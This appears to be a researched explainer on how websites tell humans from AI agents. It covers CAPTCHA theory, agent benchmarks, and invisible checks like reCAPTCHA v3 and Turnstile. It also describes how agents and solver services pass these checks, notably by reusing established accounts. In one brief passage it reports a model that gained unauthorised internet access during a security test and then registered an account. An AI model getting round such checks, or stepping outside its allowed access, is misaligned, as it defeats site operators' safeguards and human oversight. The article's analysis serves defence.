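# Tests for telling humans from AI agents online, and how they fail

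## What a test for humans has to decide, and how its errors are counted

Websites, schools, survey firms and social platforms use tests to decide whether a visitor, writer or account is human. Some tests present a puzzle, while others examine a browser, text or a digital credential, often without the person noticing. They are used for purposes such as keeping out spam and fraud or finding schoolwork that a pupil did not write.

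The idea goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing, who proposed an "imitation game" in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). In its first form, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is the woman, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and proposed this version as a substitute for the question of whether machines can think. He predicted that in about fifty years a machine would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questions. Recent language models have reached that mark in experiments.

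Online tests reverse the roles in Turing's game, because a program judges whether a visitor is human. The program is also in a weaker position than Turing's interrogator, who compared two players and knew that exactly one was a machine. An interrogator who mistook the machine for the human therefore also mistook the human for the machine. A website judges one visitor at a time, in a few seconds, without knowing how many of its visitors are machines. It can admit a machine or turn away a person, and can make either error without the other, so the two must be counted separately.

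The newest visitors are AI agents, which are programs built on an AI model, often a language model, that take actions such as browsing, typing and buying to reach a goal someone gave them. A language model is a program that developers train on a very large body of text to predict what comes next in a passage. It can write an essay or answer a question by making such predictions one after another. To operate an agent, software passes the contents of a web page to the model, the model picks a next step, such as pressing a button or filling in a field, and the software carries it out. The cycle then repeats. Meta's Muse, which became fully available in September 2026, is one such personal agent. It runs a browser on its own virtual machine in the cloud, according to *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026). A bot is any program that sends requests to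 websites automatically, and most are much simpler than Muse. For example, a search engine's crawler only fetches pages so that the engine can index them.

### Four questions

"Is this a human?" runs together four questions, and different tests address them.

- Is a person operating this session? CAPTCHAs, which are automated tests meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, address this question, and so do invisible checks, which set no puzzle and judge a visitor from the browser, account and behaviour they observe.
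- Is this account one person's only account? Proof-of-personhood systems address it, by asking for evidence that the account belongs to a real person who has no other account in the same system.
- Did a person write this text? AI-text detectors estimate the answer from the text alone, while watermark detectors look for a statistical pattern that an AI company placed in its model's output.
- Does a person answer for this action? Schemes that identify agents and record delegation (a person's authorising an agent to act, and to be recognised as acting, on that person's behalf) address this one.

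The answers can differ even in ordinary cases. When someone sends an agent to renew an insurance policy, no person operates the session, but a person is responsible for it. Someone who runs forty accounts by hand to raise a restaurant's rating will pass every CAPTCHA legitimately, but is carrying out a Sybil attack, in which one actor poses as many. A student who pastes a chatbot's essay into a form is a human visitor submitting machine-written text. When a novelist publishes their own posts through a scheduling program, software submits text that a human wrote.

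A site runs into trouble when it uses the answer to one question, such as whether a visitor is human, to answer another, such as whether the visitor is acting for a customer. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports, using data from the security company Cequence, that in one week of October 2026 an online marketplace received 414,210 visits from traffic that carried the name of a popular consumer AI agent. Every visit went to the sign-in page and returned errors, because the traffic came from attackers trying stolen passwords in bulk. A test for a human operator would have helped little, since the traffic already presented itself as automated. The marketplace needed to know whether it was acting for a customer. Genuine agents raise the same difficulty. Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes agents that act for millions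 of people through intermediaries, which hide the individual user from the website's server.

A test also covers only the moment it runs. A person can solve the puzzle or sign in, then leave the rest to a program. Some evidence suggests that people do this. HUMAN Security's *State of Agentic Traffic* (2026), a monthly count by a company that sells bot defences, reports that handling user accounts rose from 6.4% of agent activity in July to 7.1% in August, while signing in fell from 7% to 5.5%. The company tentatively suggests that users prefer to sign in themselves and then let the agent take over. If so, a check at the login page would test a real person, but an agent would carry out the actions that followed.

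### False positives, false negatives and the threshold

A positive result here means that the test classifies a user as a machine or a text as machine-written. A false positive is a human or human-written text classified that way, and a false negative is a machine or machine-written text classified as human.

Most tests produce a score, and the operator chooses a detection threshold, the score at which to start treating visitors as machines. Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for a large part of the web, scores requests from 1 to 99. According to Cloudflare's *Bot scores*, 1 means the company is "quite certain" the request was automated, and 99 means it is equally certain the request came from a human. In its public traffic statistics, the company counts scores below 30 as bots and scores of 30 or more as people, according to Cloudflare's *Bot classes*. Site owners can write their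 own rules, and can give a visitor with a doubtful score a further challenge instead of refusing entry.

Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. Suppose a site blocks every visitor who scores under 30. If it raises the threshold to 50, it will also block bots that score between 30 and 49, along with people who score in that range, perhaps because of an old browser or a shared office connection. If it lowers the threshold to 10 instead, it will admit both the people and the bots that score between 10 and 29. Only a score that separates people from bots more clearly can reduce both errors at once.

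False negatives are harder to count than false positives, because a machine that passes generates no complaint. One way to count them is to run a second method over the same traffic. Pogorelec reports that behavioural analysis at a global consumer brand blocked 3.51 million unauthorised login attempts in 31 days, and that about 82% of that traffic had not looked suspicious enough to trigger conventional bot detection. That is a very high miss rate for the conventional score, but the figure comes from a company with an interest in the comparison and leaves out any attempts that both methods missed.

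### The base rate

How far a site can trust a flag depends on the test's two error rates and on the base rate, which is the share of machines, or of machine-written texts, among everything the test examines. Suppose 5% of a site's 10,000 visitors are bots, and a test catches 90% of bots and wrongly flags 2% of people. The test flags 450 of the 500 bots and 190 of the 9,500 people, so about 30% of the 640 visitors it flags are human.

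The same test gives a much worse result when there are fewer bots. At a base rate of 0.5%, the site has 50 bots. The test catches 45 of them but also flags 199 people, so 82% of those flagged are human. In general, the human share of the flagged group is f(1 − b) ÷ [f(1 − b) + tb], where b is the base rate, t is the share of bots that the test catches and f is the share of people that it flags. When b is small, even a small fraction of the people can outnumber all the bots.

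| Base rate | Bots flagged | People flagged | Humans among those flagged | Bots among those admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 45 | 199 | 82% | 0.05% |
| 5% | 450 | 190 | 30% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 4,500 | 100 | 2% | 9% |

At a base rate of one half, which Turing's game fixes by design, a flag is good evidence of a machine. A pass is weaker evidence of a human than it is at lower base rates, since about one admitted visitor in eleven is a bot. The same software can therefore be nearly useless for accusing anyone on one site and reasonable on another, even though its error rates match the vendor's figures on both.

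The false positive rate may also be higher than 2%. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right*, cites a University of Bamberg study that found "soft block" rates of 7% to 15% from detection systems misfiring on real traffic. At those rates, between 60% and 76% of the flagged visitors in the example with 5% bots would be human. An average may hide differences in error rates between groups of people, like those between groups of writers.

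### How much traffic comes from machines

Nobody knows the base rate of bots across the whole web, and the best-known estimate comes from Cloudflare. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear write in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that more than 20% of the web sits behind the company's network. Osmonbekov reports that in June 2026 Cloudflare put bots at 57.5% of webpage requests. Thales, a French technology group that also sells security, gave a figure of 53% in 2026 but said bots overtook people in 2023. An analyst told Osmonbekov that bot traffic has no single standard measure because no provider has access to activity across the entire web.

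Cloudflare presented the June figure as a first, but its own earlier numbers make that doubtful. Belson, in *The 2025 Cloudflare Radar Year in Review*, counted requests for HTML, the files that hold a web page's text and structure. At the start of 2025, non-AI bots already made half of those requests, seven percentage points more than people did. On 2 December 2025, people made 47%, which leaves 53% for bots of all kinds. Belson warns that shares for HTML differ from shares for all types of content, and it is unclear which the June figure measures. Osmonbekov describes it as a share of webpage requests, while IBM's *The web's top user?* describes it as a share of HTTP requests, which also include images and other files. If it measures webpage requests, bots had already overtaken people before June.

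The majority that Weiss and colleagues describe includes all non-human traffic, even search crawlers, although they write that "agent traffic crossed a historic threshold". Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, uses bot, crawler and agent interchangeably and calls the data still rough, according to The Decoder's *Cloudflare CEO says the web's future is "pay to crawl"*. Cloudflare also counts requests rather than visitors, and an IBM engineer whom IBM quotes says that one question to a research agent can set off about 20 searches. Most requests could therefore be non-human even if a large majority of visitors were human.

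These statistics also come from a test with a threshold, so they are subject to its errors. The test in the worked example would report 6.4% bots when the true share was 5%, and 46% when it was 50%. Those figures can be corrected because the test's error rates are known. Correcting Cloudflare's percentage would require independent knowledge of its test's error rates.

The most-quoted figure for agent traffic specifically is 7,851% growth in 2025, from a tiny base, which *Measuring the AI-Driven Internet* (Edwards, 2026) reports from HUMAN Security's data. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*, a summary of the same research, puts agents at 1.7% of AI-driven traffic in December 2025, with crawlers and scrapers making up nearly all the rest. MediaPost's *Human Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster* quotes HUMAN's Solomon as saying that agents made up about 2% of all the traffic the company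 observed. These two shares can hardly both be right, because AI-driven traffic is only part of the total. The 1.7% figure, which implies fewer agents, looks safer. Agent traffic has continued to grow. HUMAN Security recorded 27% more of it in August 2026 than in July, and its customers' systems blocked 21.9% of it.

DataDome, another seller of bot defences, reported nearly 25 billion requests from "AI agents" in the third quarter of 2026, up 41.5% on the quarter before. Pogorelec notes that two Meta crawlers made almost half of them. The label therefore covers far more than what people usually mean by an agent. DataDome also has a category for agentic browsers, which covers programs that work through a browser as Muse does. Requests in that category rose from 12.5 million in August to 58.2 million in September. The September figure is about 0.2% of the quarter's 25 billion.

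Agents also visit some pages much more than others, so a site-wide average is a poor guide to any one page. Product and search pages accounted for 80% of the agent activity that HUMAN Security observed in August, and checkout and payment pages for 2.1%. Similarly, in Cequence's sample of 281,627 agent visits in October, 85% only read pages or compared products, according to Pogorelec, while about one in seven went on to book, buy, sign in or manage an account.

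The companies that published these counts all sell online security, and alarming growth helps them sell it. But the counts may still be too low, because they leave out agents that pass for people. A telecom carrier nearly missed one such stream of traffic. Pogorelec reports that it appeared on the carrier's sites the day after a consumer platform launched a personal agent in September 2026, and grew within three weeks from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. It signed in, completed multi-factor authentication, reviewed bills and put devices in shopping carts, while identifying itself as an ordinary desktop browser. When a new browser version came out, the carrier's customers took about two weeks to adopt it, but the share of this traffic using it rose from almost none to around 98% in about 48 hours, as happens when one operator updates a whole fleet of machines. More than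 270,000 of the traffic's transactions were scored as automated but not malicious, and it continued under monitoring.

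## CAPTCHA puzzles and the agents that solve them

A site can use a CAPTCHA, short for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart", to check whether a suspicious visitor is human. In familiar examples, the visitor reads warped letters or picks out the squares of a photograph that contain a traffic light. For most of their history, CAPTCHAs had to stop programs written to defeat them. Now they must also stop general AI agents, which can read the instructions on the page and attempt a puzzle they weren't prepared for.

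### A lock made from an unsolved problem

Luis von Ahn, Manuel Blum, Nicholas Hopper and John Langford set out the theory in *CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security* (2003). They proposed using open problems in AI the way cryptography uses the factoring of large numbers. Nobody had proved that factoring is hard, but much encryption relied on it because mathematicians had long looked for a fast method and failed to find one.

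"CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security" defines an AI problem as having three parts: a set S of instances, such as images of distorted words; a probability distribution D for drawing instances from S; and a function f that gives the right answer to each instance. A program solves the problem to the standard (δ, τ) if it answers within time τ and is right with probability at least δ. The problem is hard if no existing program meets that standard and the researchers who work on it agree that such a program would be difficult to find.

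A test is then an (α, β, η)-CAPTCHA if it meets two conditions:

- At least a fraction α of people pass it with probability greater than β.
- Anyone who had a program that passed with probability greater than η could turn it into a solution of the hard problem.

People in the fraction α fail the test less than 1 − β of the time, which limits false positives among them, and η is the highest rate of false negatives the designer will accept. The definition sets no limit on false positives among the remaining 1 − α of people.

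If the conditions hold, the test is useful whether or not a program passes it. Either it keeps programs out, or someone has solved an open problem in AI by writing a program that passes. But how hard the problem is depends on the state of research at the time. Von Ahn and colleagues accepted that nobody can prove a program will never pass a test that people pass, since the human brain may itself count as such a program.

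The argument also leaves out some ordinary ways a CAPTCHA can be defeated without benefiting AI research. An attacker can keep a solution secret. A solver service, a business that gets CAPTCHAs passed for a fee, can give the puzzle to a human worker, which solves no AI problem. And a commercial puzzle has the guarantee only if its designer has shown that passing it requires solving the hard problem. Otherwise, an attacker may find a shortcut, such as a pattern in the answers.

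### From warped letters to sliding pieces

The first widely used CAPTCHAs showed distorted text, because software that could read a printed page failed when the letters were bent or crowded together. In the same year as the theory paper, Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik published a program that read 92% of the images in a CAPTCHA Yahoo used to guard sign-ups. They had adapted a general method for recognising objects, so their program was the kind of progress von Ahn and colleagues had hoped for. By 2014 Google reported that its own software read the hardest distorted text with 99.8% accuracy. Google moved reCAPTCHA, its CAPTCHA service, towards grids of photographs.

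Image-recognition programs learned to solve the grids as well. Andreas Plesner, Tobias Vontobel and Roger Wattenhofer of ETH Zurich reported in *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (2024) that their program, which used an existing object-recognition network, passed the test 100% of the time, up from 68% to 71% for earlier programs. Passing could take several grids, but the program needed about as many as people did. They also found that the service relied heavily on cookies and browsing history, in addition to the puzzle answers. Later services such as reCAPTCHA v3 and Cloudflare's Turnstile score the browser and usually set no puzzle.

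Other designers turned to puzzles that require moving objects or reasoning, such as sliding a piece into a gap or rotating an object to match another. In *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue that most of these fail because they break down into short steps that an agent can check one at a time. In a puzzle called Bingo, for example, the visitor must swap two cells of a grid to complete a line. An agent reads the grid, goes through the possible swaps and clicks two cells. Leading models from late 2025, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, solved 80% to 90% of Bingo puzzles and every puzzle that asked them to pick out an animal.

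Both puzzles appear in *Open CaptchaWorld*, a collection that Luo, Li and colleagues had presented as difficult for agents only months earlier. In their 2025 tests on 225 puzzles of 20 types, people passed 93.3% and the best agent, which ran on OpenAI's o3 model, passed 40.0%. The later scores cover only selected types, so they do not show that agents could solve the whole collection, but puzzles of those types now offered little protection against agents.

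### HLL: ten puzzle families and three added difficulties

The overall pass rate in such a collection does not reveal why an agent fails. It may misread the picture, click in the wrong place or lose track of what it has already done. Song, Su and colleagues (2026), in *HLL*, designed a benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, to separate these causes. The initials stand for "Humanity's Last Line of Verification". Each trial runs until the agent submits an answer, uses up its allowance of moves or attempts, or reaches a limit of 20 minutes. The puzzles belong to ten families in four groups:

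- Recognition and order: typing a short distorted code, clicking objects in a photograph in a given order, and clicking icons in a given order.
- Alignment: moving a slider until a gap closes, dragging a jigsaw piece into place, and choosing the patch that completes an image.
- Restoration: swapping misplaced tiles to repair a picture, and rearranging a small board to make five in a row.
- Reasoning: solving a problem in arithmetic or logic, and selecting every image in a grid that belongs to a category.

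Song and colleagues ran eight models on pages that contained only the puzzle. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did best, passing 90.0% of the puzzles. It passed more than 96% in eight of the ten families, but only 55.5% of the ordered-icon puzzles and 63.0% of the five-in-a-row boards. Four of the five strongest models passed every distorted-code puzzle, the original form of CAPTCHA, and the fifth passed 97.75%.

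The benchmark then adds three difficulties, one at a time. First, it distracts the agent by placing the puzzle inside a realistic web page, which at the highest level also contains decoy buttons. Second, it makes the puzzle itself harder in five families, with a smaller slider handle, less room for error or more options that look alike. Third, it checks how the agent reached its answer in eight families. The page records the agent's actions and rejects a correct answer if the record does not support it, for instance because a puzzle piece reached its place without a continuous drag or the clicks followed an implausibly regular pattern.

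Each difficulty applies to a different set of families, so a fair comparison needs a separate clean-page score for each difficulty. Song and colleagues give one for the third difficulty. In the table below, the clean-page scores for the five families with hard versions are averages of their results for individual families.

| Model | Clean pages, ten families | With distractions, ten families | Clean to hard, five families | Clean to checked actions, eight families |
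|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 79.2% | 97.8% to 62.0% | 88.0% to 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8% | 65.8% | 73.7% to 24.0% | 71.3% to 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 70.4% | 79.2% to 37.0% | 65.8% to 26.3% |

Measured this way, the hard versions lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by about 36 percentage points. Comparing with its overall score of 90.0% would give a drop of 28. The check on recorded actions lowered its score by 64 points and changed the order of the models, putting Gemini 3.1 Pro well ahead.

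Claude Opus 4.6 usually had the right answer to the puzzles it failed under the action check. With the check, its score fell from 98.25% to 10% on sliders and from 96.5% to zero on tile restoration. It barely changed on the five-in-a-row board (63.0% to 60.25%), where the check mainly tests whether each move was legal. The largest drops came on puzzles where the check depended on how the agent moved. An agent's software often carries out a drag as a jump between two points, which a person's hand cannot do. A low score may therefore reflect the software that moves the pointer as much as the model that chooses where it should go.

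Some of the differences are probably noise. GPT-5.4 passed 36.5% of tile restorations on clean pages but 50.25% when the page also checked its actions. The second task includes everything in the first, so the higher score must reflect chance or a different selection of puzzles. GPT-5.4 also moved sliders better on cluttered pages (100%) than on clean ones (68.5%). A gap of ten points in a single family is weak evidence of a real difference, but a fall from 88.0% to 23.8% across eight families is far too large to be noise.

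Song and colleagues report no human results, which is a more serious gap. Their figures give each test's false negatives (agents that pass) but not its false positives (people who are rejected). A rule that rejects strange mouse movements may also reject a person with an unsteady hand or an old trackpad. Without the false-positive rate, nobody can tell whether the action check separates people from agents or just fails more of both. The benchmark also imitates only a small part of what commercial services examine, so its pass rates do not apply directly to live sites.

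### Why the results differ so much

Liu and colleagues built puzzles to exploit the weaknesses of agents, and reported a much wider gap between people and agents than HLL did. Some of the 27 puzzle families show shapes that are visible only because they move against a noisy background, while others require the visitor to count holes, fold a box mentally or assemble an animated jigsaw. People passed 98.8% of the time, compared with 5.9% for the best agent, which ran on GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting.

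Part of that gap comes from how they chose the puzzles. They tested candidate families on Gemini 3 Flash and kept a family only if the model passed fewer than 30% of a pilot set and people passed more than 90%. Low scores for that model, and for models with similar weaknesses, were therefore partly a result of the selection. This is a sensible way to design a defence, but the 5.9% describes puzzles selected because agents fail them, and a typical website's CAPTCHA has not been selected this way.

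The samples were also small for the most expensive models. GPT-5.2 attempted 135 puzzles, five from each family, and passed eight. Claude Opus 4.5 passed four of the same 135 in the main results and two in a separate comparison that used the same agent software. These counts are too low to rank the models reliably, but the models still scored far below humans.

The agent software also affects how often a model passes. Liu and colleagues mostly used Browser Use, an open-source program that lets a model control a web browser. When they kept Claude Opus 4.5 and changed only the software, the model never passed with CrewAI, passed twice with Browser Use, and passed six times with Anthropic's Claude Cowork. In one failed jigsaw, the agent inspected the right part of the page but pressed the submit button without dragging a piece.

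MirrorCAPTCHA, a 2026 benchmark of 1,000 puzzles in 18 types, gives stronger evidence of the same effect. *CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports that every agent that ran on Browser Use scored zero on six of the types, and attributes such failures to software that cannot perform some fine movements. If that is right, these agents would still score zero on those types however well their models understood the puzzles.

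Time limits explain another part of the variation. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs* tested three models from 2025 on reCAPTCHA v2, using Google's own demonstration page. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 60% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro 56% and GPT-5 28%. GPT-5 reasoned longer before each step and repeatedly clicked and unclicked the same square, so its challenges kept expiring. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, more reasoning helped slightly, raising Gemini 3 Flash from 0.6% to 3.2%, but reasoning models took between 16 and 77 minutes on a single complex puzzle. Agents that slow would time out on many live sites.

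The Roundtable figures come from 75 trials in all, so the four points between the first two models probably represent a single trial. They also count a trial as passed if the agent eventually got through, and an agent could attempt several grids. Results for individual grids were lower and depended heavily on their type:

| Type of grid | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
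| Fixed 3×3 grid | 47.1% | 56.3% | 22.7% |
| 3×3 grid that replaces clicked images | 21.2% | 13.3% | 2.1% |
| 4×4 grid with objects across squares | 0.0% | 1.9% | 1.1% |

Agents often mistook the replacement images for an error message and tried to undo their clicks. On the large grid, they nearly always selected perfect rectangles, whatever the shape of the object. The three researchers who ran the test found the large grids the easiest of the three puzzle types. They work for a company that is building systems to prove that users are human.

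In 2024, ETH Zurich's program passed the same version of reCAPTCHA every time. General agents did worse a year later because they had to work out how to navigate the page, while the earlier program was built only to solve this puzzle. Site operators who find that ChatGPT or Claude cannot pass their puzzle therefore still know little about whether it would stop a program built for it.

### Newer models and specialised ones

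Zhang and colleagues (September 2026) tested somewhat newer models on 4,000 puzzles of the 20 types in Open CaptchaWorld. Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in May 2026, passed 69.2%. Claude Sonnet 4, by then more than a year old, passed 55.6%, and GPT-5.4 passed 49.4%. Two human annotators passed 94.1%. The agents saw only screenshots and had to give exact click positions, without the list of page elements that Browser Use supplies. This may be one reason GPT-5.4 passed only 20.0% of the Bingo puzzles, whereas Liu and colleagues found that older models passed 80% or more of puzzles of that type. Gemini 3.5 Flash passed 93.5% of the Bingo puzzles in Zhang and colleagues' test.

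The averages combine puzzles with very different gaps between people and models. When asked to click every image in a grid that matched a description, people passed 65.5% of the time and GPT-5.4 passed 64.0%, so that puzzle hardly separates the two. On a slider puzzle, people passed 99.5% of the time and the best of the large commercial models passed 40.0%. No model passed more than 22.5% of the time when asked to count the total on several dice in a photograph, although people also failed about one time in six.

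Zhang and colleagues then trained a small open model on puzzles of the same types. Its pass rate rose from 11.4% to 71.7%, slightly above the best commercial model in the comparison. Early on, the model rarely got as far as submitting an answer, so most of its failures then had little to do with perception. Larger versions of the same model did no better without the training. The result fits the prediction of von Ahn and colleagues in an unexpected way. A CAPTCHA of this kind tests whether a program can read a page, decide what to do, act in the right place and check the outcome. AI companies are already working on those skills because customers want agents that can book and buy things, so they can weaken CAPTCHAs without setting out to break them.

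Evidence on the most capable models is thin and mixed. *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (Capelouto, September 2026) reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had struggled with a sign-up CAPTCHA after gaining unauthorised access to the internet during a security test. The model went over the same images so many times that the challenge expired, according to *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026). Anthropic's own report shows that the model eventually registered an account.

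According to unofficial reports the same month, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished all 48 levels of "I'm Not a Robot", Neal Agarwal's browser game of increasingly absurd CAPTCHAs. Schneier, a security expert, cited both these reports and the account of Mythos 5, and wrote that it was hard to know what to believe. One of his readers, who had spent years in biology, could not get past level 4, where players must identify vegetables.

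Both accounts could be true. They concern different models, and an agent that works slowly can still finish a game without a short deadline, while it may run out of time on a sign-up page. If GPT-6 Astra did finish the game, it would be unsafe to treat the scores of GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 as the limit of what agents can do.

### What the puzzles cost people

Harder puzzles keep out more agents but also burden people more, and that burden was already heavy before agents arrived. Andrew Searles and colleagues, in *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023), had 1,400 people solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs of the kinds that popular websites used. Distorted text took them 9 to 15 seconds, and they got between 50% and 84% right, depending on the version. Google's image grids took 15 to 26 seconds, with 81% right. Programs in earlier research had read distorted text in under a second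 with 99.8% accuracy, so a site that checked only the answers would have passed programs more often than people.

Participants who met the puzzles while opening an account were also more likely to give up than those whom Searles and colleagues had simply asked to solve them. A shop or newspaper loses a customer each time someone gives up, and it may never learn why.

The new puzzles designed to resist agents take longer still. In the study by Liu and colleagues, people needed 31 seconds on average, and about two minutes to match views of a wireframe. The 98.8% human pass rate comes from regular computer users with a background in computer science, who had no time limit. Liu and colleagues also tested eight people without that background, who passed 85.2% of the puzzles. The lowest scorer, who was in their eighties, passed 18 of 27.

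Because most visitors are human, that difference greatly affects how many of the visitors who fail are people. Suppose again that 5% of visitors are bots, and that every bot does as well as GPT-5.2, so the puzzle stops 94.1% of them. About 20% of the visitors who fail are human if people fail 1.2% of the time, and about 75% are human if people fail 14.8% of the time. Most sites allow another try, which reduces the harm but also gives the bots another chance.

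CAPTCHAs are hardest for disabled users. A blind person's screen-reading software cannot describe the picture in a visual CAPTCHA without giving away the answer, and many services therefore offer a recording of spoken letters or words instead. Jeffrey Bigham and Anna Cavender tested such recordings with 89 blind web users in 2009 and found that the participants solved fewer than half on the first attempt. The recordings require good hearing and a good memory, and people who are both deaf and blind can use neither version. Speech recognition has made audio puzzles easy for machines to solve.

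Puzzles that depend on movement may exclude more people. All 27 families in the collection by Liu and colleagues are visual, and several require dragging. They acknowledge that CAPTCHAs can fall hardest on disabled users, and that real deployments would need alternatives. HLL's hard sliders have smaller handles and stricter tolerances, which would make them harder for someone with a tremor. A check that expects a continuous drag could reject a person who controls the computer by keyboard or eye movement. The fraction α leaves these people out, and the average pass rate can be 98.8% even if one group never passes.

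Slow connections are a smaller obstacle. Each animated puzzle loads up to 9.2 megabytes of images, so Liu and colleagues suggest giving lighter puzzles to visitors with poor connections. If those puzzles are also easier for agents to solve, agents will be able to get into the site more easily.

### Raising an attacker's costs

Defenders of CAPTCHAs reply that a puzzle can be useful even if machines sometimes pass it. Spam, fake accounts and password-guessing are profitable only in bulk, so a small cost per attempt may be enough to make them unprofitable. If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, each pass costs c ÷ p on average. A website can raise that cost by making attempts more expensive or by making them fail more often.

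Liu and colleagues rely partly on this argument. GPT-5.2 cost $3,122 to run on its 135 puzzles and passed eight, or about $390 per pass. They conclude that attacks would be "financially ruinous" at any budget, but their figures do not support this. Gemini 3 Flash cost $6.50 to run on the full collection of 519 puzzles and passed 3.2%, or about 39 cents per pass. That would discourage someone who wants a million spam accounts, but not someone reselling concert tickets at a profit of $100 each.

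The cost of a pass can also fall sharply for a single type of puzzle. When Liu and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash a written hint for each family of puzzles, its overall pass rate only doubled, to 6.4%. But on a puzzle that asks visitors to click red dots as they appear, it rose from 15% to 100%. If each attempt cost the usual amount, a pass on that puzzle would cost little more than a cent. A site that lets visitors ask for a different puzzle is only as well protected as its weakest type, so it would have to notice the higher pass rate and withdraw the red dots quickly. Solver services also limit the cost, since no attacker will pay more for a pass by an AI model than a human worker charges.

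Repeated attempts help a program less than they would if each attempt were independent. At an earlier stage, the model trained by Zhang and colleagues had a 70.5% pass rate and succeeded at least once in five tries 86.0% of the time. With independent attempts, that figure would have been 99.8% (1 − 0.295⁵). The model kept failing on the same kinds of puzzle, so limiting the number of attempts and varying the type of puzzle both have some value.

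Elsewhere in the paper, Liu and colleagues are stricter, calling even a 50% pass rate for machines a critical failure because one breach may be enough to reach sensitive data. Which standard applies depends on what the puzzle guards. A forum that receives ten thousand spam posts a day benefits if a CAPTCHA stops nine thousand of them. A sign-up page benefits much less if the visitor needs only one account and can keep trying, as Mythos 5 did.

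## Invisible checks that score the browser instead of setting a puzzle

Many sites now check most visitors without setting a puzzle. A script on the page records details of the browser and how the visitor uses it, and sends them to a security company, whose software estimates whether the visitor is human. Two widely used checks of this kind are Google's reCAPTCHA v3, released in 2018, and Cloudflare's Turnstile, released in 2022.

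### How a visit becomes a score

When someone signs in to a site that uses v3, the script sends its observations to Google and receives a token, a short-lived code for that visit. The site's server passes the token back to Google, which returns a score between 0.0 and 1.0. According to Google's *reCAPTCHA v3*, a guide for site owners, 1.0 means the visit is very likely good and 0.0 means it is very likely a bot. The guide gives 0.5 as the default threshold, so a site that keeps it treats a visitor who scores 0.3 as a bot.

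Google keeps the formula secret, but *Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026) lists the kinds of evidence that go into it: cursor movement, the rhythm of scrolling and typing, the reputation of the network address, and the browser's fingerprint, which is the combination of settings and hardware details that distinguishes it from other browsers. Google can also use any of its own cookies, the small files that let a site recognise a returning browser. Turnstile mainly checks whether the browser is the program it appears to be, and gives the site a pass or a fail.

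The site decides what to do with a low v3 score. Google advises against simply blocking the visitor, and suggests asking for a second proof of identity at login or sending a risky comment to a moderator. A person with a low score is then delayed rather than locked out. A site can also lose its protection without noticing. Rijo reports that v3 gives every visitor a score of 0.9 once a site has used its one million free assessments for the month. At the default threshold, every bot would then pass.

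Sites adopted these checks mainly because puzzles drive customers away. Cloudflare reports, in figures cited by Rijo, that Turnstile cut the company's use of challenges by 91% and the average time a visitor spent on a challenge from 32 seconds to about one second. A script can also observe a visitor throughout a visit instead of testing them only at the moment a puzzle appears.

To measure how common the checks are, *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) examined the landing pages of 350,174 popular sites. It found 35,786 that loaded at least one of four services. reCAPTCHA v3 was on 24,073 of them, or 67%. The older reCAPTCHA v2, which uses a checkbox and image grids, was on 8,908, Turnstile on 1,642, and hCaptcha, a rival puzzle service, on 1,164. A site may load a check but ignore the result, and the count excludes checks on inner pages. It may understate Turnstile in particular,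 which runs nearly 3 billion times a day at points such as login and checkout, according to Cloudflare's *Introducing Precursor*.

### What solver services could not sell

Ousat and colleagues then put the four services on their own login forms and tried to get machines past them. They began with seven solver services, which charged from $0.10 to $5.00 per thousand CAPTCHAs. A solver service returns a token for its client to submit. The team made 100 attempts with each solver service on each check it supported, and counted a token only if the company behind the check accepted it.

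| Check | Solver services that offered it | Tokens accepted |
|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA v2 | 7 | 100% |
| Turnstile | 6 | 100% |
| hCaptcha, easy puzzles | 2 | 100% |
| hCaptcha, hard puzzles | 2 | 58% and 100% |
| reCAPTCHA v3 | 7 | 0% to 63%, average 23% |

Three of the seven never passed v3. Ousat and colleagues suggest that this is because a v2 token shows only that someone solved a puzzle, while v3 scores the session that produced the token, and a solver's session has little history. Turnstile complicates their contrast between puzzles and invisible checks, because it sets no puzzle either, yet the solver services passed it every time. Making the test invisible was therefore not enough to stop them, and v3's advantage probably came from the history it uses.

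The 23% average also makes v3 look stronger than it is, because an attacker can choose the best service. That service charged at most $3.00 per thousand and succeeded 63% of the time, so a pass cost at most about half a cent.

### An established account passes, whoever is using it

An AI agent controls the browser that v3 examines, so it can supply the history that a solver service lacks. Ousat and colleagues tested the same four agents in different browsers, with 20 trials of each combination. v3 scored the agents at 0.1 when the browser had no account or a newly created one. When the browser had an established Google account with a history of ordinary use, they scored between 0.7 and 1.0 on the logins they completed.

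The language model behind the agent did not affect the verdict. In a further 800 attempts with two agents and four models, the agents completed 710 logins, all of which scored at least 0.9. In the other 90, the agent never finished the form. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, completed 98% or 99% of its attempts, depending on the agent software. Much stronger models still fail many CAPTCHA puzzles, so v3 was the easier test for an agent with the right browser.

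Turnstile's verdicts varied with the browser program and with how the agent's clicks and keystrokes reached the page. Adding the established account changed none of the verdicts.

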